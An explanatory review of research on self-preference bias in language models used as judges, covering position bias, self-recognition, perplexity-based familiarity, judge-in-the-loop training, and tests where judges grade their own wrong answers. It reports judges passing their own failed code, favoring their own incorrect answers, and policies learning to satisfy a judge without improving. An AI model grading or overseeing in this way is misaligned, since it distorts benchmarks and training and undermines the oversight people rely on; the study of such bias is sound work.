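# Self-preference bias when one language model both writes and judges

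## What self-preference is and how a model comes to grade itself

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Developers also use these models to grade text. Such a model, usually called a judge, receives a question, one or more answers and instructions, and returns a score or a choice. The same model often serves as both writer and judge, so a judge may well be grading its own work. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above other text. It can distort the rankings people use to choose between models. It can also distort training, because developers now use judges' verdicts to train the models that wrote the answers.

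### Why models grade text, and in what formats

Much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as writing an engaging travel blog post, has no single correct answer that a program can check. Human readers can judge the results, but this takes time and money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace them. They wrote 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups and ran a website where visitors voted between two anonymous chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

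That result made large comparisons practical. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question, for a total of 4,960 rankings. The physicians who were to check the same material had not finished when the paper came out.

Training needs even more verdicts than ranking does. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists several methods that depend on them: reward modeling, in which one model's scores guide the training of another; constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes answers against a set of written principles; and self-refinement, in which a model criticizes its own answer and then rewrites it.

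Judges work in two formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (8 models make 28 pairs, 80 make 3,160). They also note that single scores can miss small differences and tend to change when the developer switches to a new judge.

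In a newer variant of single-answer grading, the judge receives a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "the answer contains no commas", and decides whether the answer meets each one. Pombal, Rei and Martins note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that developers use rubrics both for benchmarks and as a source of reward in training.

### Position bias and the two orders

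Pairwise comparison introduces position bias, an error unrelated to who wrote the answers. Many judges favor whichever answer the prompt shows first, or whichever it shows second. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so on 23.8%, and on 75% it chose the answer shown first in both orders. The test was hard, since a human reader would also have been unable to choose between the answers in some pairs.

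Later models vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs. The verdict did not reverse with the order in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Newer models still have the problem. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared judges on text summaries, the order affected 908 verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose the second answer both times in 794 of those cases, and the first answer both times in one. The order affected only 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, and these favored one position much less strongly.

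Studies of self-preference first have to control for the order of the answers. If the judge's own answer always comes first, a habit of choosing the first answer will look exactly like favoritism. The standard remedy is to show each pair twice, once in each order, but experimenters combine the two verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also count a win when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other, and record a tie when the two verdicts contradict each other. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders, because GPT-4 reversed its choice on 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%.

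Showing a judge each pair in both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for self-preference, but the bias can still hide the judge's preference. A judge that always takes the first answer will choose its own text exactly 50% of the time, whatever it would have chosen on the merits. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which models chose between a description by a person and a description by a model. In the runs that recorded position, order alone decided a median of 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, and 83% of the time once he removed the items that order had decided.

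Swapping the order can also reduce accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it made three judges 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points less accurate on a test set of deliberately misleading pairs. Grading one answer at a time does not fully avoid order effects either, since the order in which a prompt lists its rubric also shifts the verdict, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026).

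### Preferring, favoring unfairly and recognizing

Researchers first noticed models favoring their own answers in the chatbot benchmarks of 2023. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to determine whether the bias existed.

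Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own text over other text, or score it higher, whether or not it is better. Self-preference bias is the part of that preference that the quality of the text does not justify. The literature often blurs this distinction. Panickssery and colleagues describe self-preference in their abstract as favoring one's own text when the quality is equal, but their later definition does not mention quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is stricter than most papers and defines the bias as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model.

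The medical study by Ansari and colleagues shows why a high rate of choosing oneself does not prove bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above those of its rivals in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also put Opus first by a wide margin, so most of those choices may have been correct. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked itself above its rivals in only 18.8% of comparisons, but it still placed its answers about a third of a position higher than the other judges did. Opus also overrated itself relative to the other judges, by about one position out of eight. The raw rates do not show how much either model overrated itself. The other judges are also models, so their ranking is only a proxy for medical quality. The formulas that separate bias from quality, using questions with checkable answers, come later.

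Self-recognition is distinct from self-preference. It is a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text written by others, and experimenters measure it by asking the model either "which of these two did you write?" or "did you write this?". Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition drives preference, but they point out that one can exist without the other.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it chose words it found likely. The researchers compared judges' choices with those of human voters, using conversations from the voting website of Zheng and colleagues. Most of the judges whose perplexity they could compute favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people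 did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the low-perplexity answer was the judge's own or another model's. Such a judge will favor its own text on average, even without recognizing it as its own.

One of their examples makes the point in miniature. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some. GPT-4 first explains that, as a language model, it cannot see the objects around the user, and then lists some. The human voter preferred the direct answer, and GPT-4 preferred the one with the disclaimer. A shared habit of adding disclaimers would be enough to explain that choice. (GPT-4 was not among the models in the perplexity test, so in its case the explanation remains a guess.)

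GPT-5, a newer model, also shows signs of self-preference but little sign of recognizing its own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and GPT-5 almost always answered no, even when the text was its own. Yet when Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 judge computer code, it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, against about 2% for programs by unrelated models. The two results come from different tasks, and GPT-5's stated reasoning suggests it was reluctant to claim authorship when uncertain, not necessarily unable to recognize its own text. Part of the gap on code may also arise because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

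Among nine other judges in the same code experiment, however, the excess leniency appeared only on programs that the judge identified as its own when asked. How well a model recognizes its own text also depends heavily on how it is asked. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more accurate when shown pairs of texts than single texts, and that they tend to claim whichever text they rate as better. So a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it, but recognition may still strengthen the preference.

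### From grading to training

A benchmark uses a verdict once. In training, the verdict changes the model that writes the next answer. Engineers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The loop in its common form runs like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question. Because it picks each word partly at random, the answers differ.
2. The judge scores the answers, or compares them two at a time.
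3. The training program pairs a highly rated answer, labeled "preferred", with a poorly rated one, labeled "rejected".
4. After collecting many such pairs, the program updates the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely.
5. The updated policy answers a fresh batch of questions, and the loop starts again.

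A common method for the fourth step is direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a fixed reference copy of the policy so that the model does not wander too far from where it began. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [ m(preferred) − m(rejected) ] )

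where m(y) is the logarithm of the policy's probability for answer y divided by the reference copy's probability for it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the reference copy holds the policy back.

The method uses the labels as given, and this formula has no term for truth or quality, so if the judge labeled the worse answer "preferred", the update makes worse answers more likely.

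Self-preference is less obvious in this loop than in a benchmark, because all the candidate answers come from the same model and the judge has no other model's text to mark down. But if Wataoka and colleagues are right that judges reward familiar text, a judge that resembles the policy will tend to prefer the policy's most typical answers, and it may accept mistakes it would also make. The next round then starts from a policy that produces more of those answers and mistakes. Pombal and colleagues describe this danger as a feedback loop in which models come to satisfy their own preferences without getting better at the task. Whether this happens, and how fast, is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on where the judge is placed in the loop.

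In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, scores them under a different prompt, and learns from the scores. This arrangement needs the fewest resources because the same weights do both jobs. Every update to the writer therefore also changes the grader, which might make it a more skilled judge or might lower its standards as its answers get worse.

A developer can instead save a copy of the model at the start and use it as the judge throughout. Because this copy is frozen, a score means the same in the tenth round as in the first. But the judge keeps any preferences and blind spots it shared with the policy at the start, and the policy can learn to exploit them over many rounds.

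The judge can also be a related model, either a larger or smaller one from the same family or one trained on the same data. A larger related model may catch errors that the policy misses, though the two are likely to share tendencies. A third option is an unrelated model from another developer and family. It costs more to run than a model already at hand and has its own biases, but there is less reason to expect them to match the policy's. It can be hard to establish how unrelated two models are, because many models have trained on text that other models wrote. Pombal and colleagues used family names to decide which models were related and left open how relatedness should be measured.

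## Do models recognize their own text, and favor it for that reason?

A judge might favor its own text because it recognizes the text as its own, or because it prefers a certain style of writing that its own text has. Hiding the author should remove the bias if it depends on recognition, but would do much less about a preference for a style. A judge with that preference would also favor any other model that writes the same way.

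### The summarization experiment

Panickssery and colleagues proposed the recognition hypothesis after an experiment on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized each article, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers standardized punctuation and capital letters so that formatting would not reveal who or what wrote each summary.

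The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. They asked it in one prompt which summary it had written, and in a separate prompt which it preferred. The model had to answer "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability it gave each digit and averaged the results over both orders of the pair, so a score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

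GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models were close to guessing, with GPT-3.5 averaging 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN, and Llama 2 averaging 0.51 on both. All three found it easiest to tell their own summaries from human ones. Position bias makes the weaker models' scores hard to interpret, since they reversed most of their choices when the order of the summaries changed. On the CNN articles, Llama 2 gave the same digit in both orders for nearly every pair, so its average of 0.51 is almost no evidence about recognition. GPT-4's accuracy was higher on the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders, at about 78% on XSUM and 96% on CNN.

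GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, with scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN. GPT-3.5 preferred its own on XSUM (0.58) but not on CNN (0.43), and Llama 2 showed no clear preference. When two models judged the same pairs, with one summary from each model, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. The sum would have been exactly 1 if they had agreed about quality, so on some articles each model must have preferred its own summary. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it does not show which model was wrong. Roytburg and colleagues later re-ran it with such a measure and added a stand-in control, which replaces the judge's own summary with an equally bad one from another model.

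The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles and the correct answer to "which summary did you write?". They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy. GPT-3.5's scores fit that claim: 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN when trained on the same dataset, and about 0.75 when trained on the other one. Llama 2's scores fit it less well, since none of its recognition runs averages above 0.80 in the paper's appendix. The appendix also lists a score of 0.95 for a Llama 2 model trained to answer "1" every time, which should score 0.5 by construction. That is probably an error, and a reason to rely mainly on the GPT-3.5 results.

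Preference rose along with recognition. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 started with a recognition score of 0.54 and a preference score of 0.58. After two training examples the scores were 0.63 and 0.62, after ten they were 0.67 and 0.66, and after 500 they were both 0.90. This nearly linear relationship between the two scores is the paper's main result.

### Attempts to establish cause

Training a model to recognize itself could change its preferences through some side effect of training. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one with the better readability score (a formula based on the length of words and sentences). They also trained models to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. GPT-3.5 scored as follows when it both trained and was tested on CNN articles:

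| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control models fall on the same line as the models trained for recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, since preference follows recognition whatever the training task. But similar prompts may explain part of this pattern. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical apart from the question, and each requires a single-digit answer. A model that has learned to sort summaries by length may keep doing so when the question changes, and a model that has learned to pick its own summaries may do the same. After learning to pick longer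 summaries, GPT-3.5 mostly attributed its own summaries to someone else, and it preferred the other summaries about as often.

Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model uses length to recognize its own text, then length is part of how recognition works rather than a competing explanation. This is fair, but it also means the control tasks cannot settle the question.

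The researchers also tested whether the causation might run in reverse, with training improving a model's summaries and the model then claiming them as its own because they are good. They had judges compare summaries written after training with summaries written before it, excluding runs in which training had damaged the model (some produced only the characters "1" and "2"). In the remaining runs, the average preference for the newer summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would indicate no preference, so the judges did not find that training had improved the summaries.

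This rules out only one version of reverse causation. A judge might still claim a text as its own because it rates the text highly, whether or not training improved the writing. St. Amand and colleagues found that this happens often. They gave 18 model configurations nearly identical prompts about authorship and about quality. When the models compared two texts, their answers to one question explained 61% to 89% of the variation in their answers to the other, depending on the type of text.

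### Telling the judge who wrote the text

In another experiment, which needed no training, Panickssery and colleagues added the author's name after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped names, so in both cases it favored the summary that carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The effect was much weaker on CNN, where GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The names did not affect Llama 2's preference on either dataset.

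A judge might also favor a summary labeled "GPT-4" because it associates GPT-4 with good writing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

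Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On each of the four qualities, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighboring scores. For the test with labels, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally without labels. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled "your own" than when labeled "another model", and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Six of them raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5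 only lowered scores for selections labeled as another model's.

The researchers repeated the label test on 90 research proposals written by the models. The label again raised overall scores, by about 0.2 points out of 10, but it lowered scores for feasibility.

These results are good evidence that telling a judge it wrote a text can change its verdict. They matter directly for methods such as self-refinement, in which the model is often told that it is reviewing its own answer. In an ordinary benchmark, the judge is not told who wrote each answer, so it would have to infer this from the text.

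### How well models recognize themselves

Models often fail to recognize their own text. Bai and colleagues had ten models write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, then asked each model which of the ten had written each text. Accuracy was about 10% at both lengths, no better than guessing. At the longer length, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' stated reasoning showed that they guessed this way because they associated polished writing with the best-known developers. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it reasoned that GPT-5 did not exist yet.

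The ten models did no better on the simpler question "did you write this?" Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, even though longer texts should contain more clues.

St. Amand and colleagues found that models recognize their own text more easily when they can compare two texts, and that some do so better than they could by judging quality alone. The researchers used ratings from human votes to estimate how well a model would distinguish its own text from that of an equally strong rival. When the models saw both texts in one message, 21 of 23 configurations scored above chance, 17 of them by more than the statistical uncertainty. Recognition therefore seems to be real but modest, and it is easy to confuse with a judgment of quality.

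St. Amand and colleagues also ran what may be the best test so far of whether recognition causes preference. They trained three models to recognize their own text, then had them rank answers by many models to 805 everyday instructions. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. When GPT-OSS was instead trained to label Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to label text by a larger GPT-OSS model as its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

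Ranking many answers is very different from choosing between "1" and "2", so a habit of answering similar prompts alike is a weaker explanation here than in the summarization experiment. Training GPT-OSS and Qwen on yes-or-no questions about who wrote a single text also increased their self-preference. But rewarding a model for claiming text in Qwen's style as its own might teach it to favor that style in general, even without a belief about authorship.

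### Familiarity as a rival explanation

Wataoka and colleagues doubt that recognition is needed at all, since judges may simply favor predictable text, that is, text with low perplexity. To compute the perplexity of an answer, one feeds it to the model a fragment at a time and notes the probability p that the model gave to each fragment, given the question and everything before it. For an answer of N fragments,

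perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every fragment a probability of one in ten, and 1 if the model was certain of every fragment. Every model that Wataoka and colleagues could measure assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers.

They began by measuring how strongly each judge favored itself, using conversations in which people had already voted for one of two answers. Their formula borrows a definition of fairness from research on discrimination, where a fair classifier should be equally accurate for each group:

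bias = P(judge agrees with people, when people preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with people, when people preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer (42.5%). The difference between these two rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three weak models had slightly negative scores, which means they undervalued their own answers.

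The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its bias. People preferred its answers in 88% of these pairs, and when one side wins that often, a larger share of the votes for the other side will be careless or a matter of taste. Even a fair judge would disagree with many of those votes, and the formula counts those disagreements as bias because it treats each human vote as correct.

To test the familiarity hypothesis, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two. In each group they counted how often the judge chose the first answer and how often people did. They then compared the pairs that included the judge's own answer with the pairs that did not. If judges favored their own answers because they recognized them, those answers should have had an extra advantage, but the researchers found that authorship made little difference to most of the judges.

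Later Llama models' judgments also correlated with perplexity more strongly than human judgments did, but the data contained no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers could not repeat the second step. The best evidence for the familiarity explanation therefore comes from weak models from 2023, which do not include GPT-4, the judge with the strongest measured bias. The study is also correlational. Predictable text may be clearer or more conventional, and judges may be responding to those qualities instead of familiarity.

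*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) confirms that models process their own text differently. The study measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is how uncertain the model is about the next fragment of text. Five models each read answers by all five, and every model was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was largest in models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in those of about 2 billion. Lower uncertainty could make text feel familiar to a judge, but it could also be how the judge recognizes its own text, so the familiarity and recognition explanations may overlap.

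Pombal and colleagues compared both explanations on tasks where a program could check the answer. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism. For outputs in the lowest quarter of perplexity, the judge should find other models' text familiar too, so familiarity alone would predict a ratio near 1. The ratio for these outputs was 0.94 on simple instructions, such as "use no commas", but 1.48 on computer code.

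Splitting the same judges' results by recognition gave a larger contrast on code. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not, so judges were actually harsher on their own failures when they did not recognize them. On the simple instructions, the ratios were similar, at 1.16 and 1.09. The result on code does not prove that recognition caused the leniency. A judge that mistakenly thinks a program is correct may both pass it and claim it as its own because of that mistake, as the work of St. Amand and colleagues would suggest.

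### Disguising the author

If recognition causes favoritism, making a text harder to recognize should reduce the favoritism. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. This let them measure harmful self-preference, the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong.

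In these harmful cases, judges that labeled an answer as their own were much more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63). The researchers then had a separate model replace two words of the judge's reason with synonyms. Research on detecting machine-written text gives some support to the idea that such a small change could matter. A model's own text is near a peak in the probability that model assigns to text, so even small edits make it noticeably less probable.

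Harmful self-preference fell in all five of the main judges. The paper's appendix gives exact figures for four more:

| Judge | Harmful self-preference, before → after | Self-recognition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

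The edits might have reduced the preference by making the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the edits, and these people saw no difference in quality.

The edits therefore had some special effect on the author's own verdict, but it is less clear that they worked by preventing recognition. Before the edits, Mistral identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it picked its own wrong answer in nearly three quarters of the harmful cases. The edits lowered its recognition by about one percentage point and its harmful self-preference by almost seven. A similar mismatch appeared when the researchers had another model rewrite programs in a different style without changing what they did.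 When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55% after the rewriting, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. These samples were small, but synonyms and restyled code also make the text less predictable to the judge, so familiarity would explain the result at least as well as recognition, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

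The researchers next had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This was a stronger disguise than changing a few words in the judge's answer. Self-preference and self-recognition both rose, though the researchers had expected self-preference to fall again.

Their explanation is that style had been only one of the clues. Once both answers sounded alike, they still chose different options, and the judge favored the option it agreed with. It could also identify its own answer in the same way, as the one that reached the conclusion it would have reached. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief, as opposed to shared style. (Another possibility is that a model does a poor job of paraphrasing an argument it considers wrong. The human comparison confirmed the quality of the answers only for the synonym edits.)

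To see which clue mattered more, the researchers had the judge write a reason for its competitor's correct option and had the competitor write a reason for the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to pick the correct option when they had written the reason for it. For them, a familiar style could outweigh agreement with their original answer. The two weaker judges became more likely to stay with their own wrong option when the competitor had written the reason for it.

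Disguising a judge's own text can therefore remove only part of the problem. Rewording may hide the judge's style, but it has to keep the answer's content, and a judge that believes a wrong answer will tend to choose it however it is worded. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, which is hardly possible. Much of the self-preference that remains after a good disguise may be ordinary error unrelated to authorship.

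The distinction also complicates the familiarity hypothesis. Paraphrasing should have made the competitor's wording more predictable to the judge, and so weakened any self-preference based on familiar wording. But perplexity depends on the question as well as the wording, and a conclusion that the judge rates as wrong may remain improbable to it in any style. The experiment is therefore consistent with a broad version of the hypothesis, in which judges favor what they would have generated themselves, but a narrow version about word choice does not explain the result.

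The label experiment of Chae and colleagues is harder to reconcile with familiarity, even in the broad version. Judges scored the same selection differently depending on whether the prompt called it their own, and a label does not make the selection itself more familiar. The researchers also point out that each model had recognizable habits in what it selected. A simple statistical classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Judges should therefore have found their own selections the most familiar, yet they did not favor them without labels. This second argument is weaker because the researchers did not measure perplexity, and choosing from ready-made sentences may not produce the same familiarity as predicting each word.

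### Style and shared training data

Multiple-choice questions bring out disagreements about facts. Style may matter more in open-ended tasks, where two different answers can both be good. But without an answer key, it is harder to say how much a judge's preference exceeds what its text deserves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a substitute, which they call a gold judgment. Their measure is simple:

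bias score = share of comparisons the judge awards to itself − share the gold judges award to it

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) gave Qwen 54.5%, so by this measure it slightly underrated itself, even though it preferred its own answers more than half the time. The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs, which is decent, but the three models could still share a bias.

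An incompetent judge can also get a high bias score without favoring itself. If it guesses at random, it picks its own answers in half the comparisons, even if they deserve to win very few. This could explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points when it compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Mahbub and Feng, who had an answer key and removed inconsistent verdicts, found harmful self-preference mainly in their three larger models.

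To test the role of style, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. The attractive style cut the bias score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no chatbot training, from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The humorous style cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. Larger models started with lower scores, which also fell. A common style reduced self-preference here but increased it in Mahbub and Feng's experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, because everyday requests give two models less to disagree about than questions with one correct answer. An outside model also did the rewriting, so neither answer ended up in the judge's own style.

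Part of the bias remained after the rewriting, and the researchers next looked at where a shared taste might come from. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's bias score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' own chatbot versions of the two models, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6 when they judged each other.

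Training on the same conversations probably made the two models write more alike and judge answers by similar criteria, so each had less basis for preferring its own text to the other's. That does not necessarily make either of them a fairer judge in general. Both might favor text that fits their shared criteria over a third model's writing, and the experiment compared them only with each other.

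## Tests with checkable answers: deserved preference, harmful preference and plain error

When a judge prefers its own solution to a math problem, the preference is deserved if that solution is right, and harmful if it is wrong and the rival's is right. Tests with an answer key can distinguish these cases, but most tests on summaries and chat cannot. Even a harmful choice may be plain error rather than favoritism, because a model that failed to solve a problem may also fail to see which of two solutions is correct.

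### Eleven judges and seven opponents

Chen, Wei and colleagues had each of eleven models compare its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The judges came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their opponents ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the judges used the same material: 500 competition math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU), and a set of short Python exercises (MBPP+), where a program ran the code to test it. The judges were not told which model wrote each answer. In the main experiment they gave a verdict of A, B or tie without reasoning first.

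To measure judging skill, the researchers kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer and counted how often the judge picked it. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge better, with correlations of 0.795 on math, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 on code (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself. Every pair includes the judge's own answer, so a judge that always picked itself would be right whenever it had solved the problem and its opponent had not. Its judging accuracy would then rise with its math skill, even if it never read the answers. This effect can be large. Against the much smaller Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer every time that answer was the wrong one, yet its judging accuracy was 98.8% because its own answer was so rarely the wrong one. Pairs written by two other models would test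 judging skill better.

Strong models also preferred their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500 and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well. Qwen2.5-72B's share was lower on factual questions (84%) and code (85%). Weak judges did far worse. Qwen2.5-3B's share on factual questions was only 41%.

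For problems that a strong model gets wrong, the relevant figure is the harmful self-preference rate, which is how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right.

For Qwen2.5-72B, this rate was 86% on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. On math and factual questions, models that solved more problems tended to have higher harmful rates. Chen, Wei and colleagues consider this a safety problem, because a capable model overseeing other systems might dismiss a better answer when its own answer is wrong.

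The 86% needs some caution because it is the unweighted average of seven rates, one for each opponent. Five are 100%, and the other two are 53% (GPT-4o) and 50% (Mistral Small). A model of this size seldom fails a problem that a tiny model solves, so a rate of 100% may come from a handful of problems. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers for this judge. They averaged the probabilities behind its verdicts instead of counting the verdicts, and got a harmful rate of 54%.

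The link between model strength and harmful preference also depends a good deal on the Qwen models. On MATH500, their rates of harmful preference rise from 57% for the smaller ones to 71% at 32 billion parameters and 86% at 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of only 34%, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The published figures for the weakest judges are inconsistent. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's in 1.2% of 500 comparisons, which is six. Its harmful rate against GPT-4o is 36.3%, which no count of six or fewer can produce. The two calculations probably treat ties differently.

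### Wrong answers that the judge believes

Mahbub and Feng identified a judge's belief in a wrong answer as one source of self-preference. The same belief can also lead the judge to choose that answer when another model wrote it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that shared mistakes can bias a judge's grades without any favoritism. The researchers used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. This judge never read the other models' text, so neither style nor authorship could affect the grades. Yet each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. The researchers suggest that related models may favor one another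 for the same reason.

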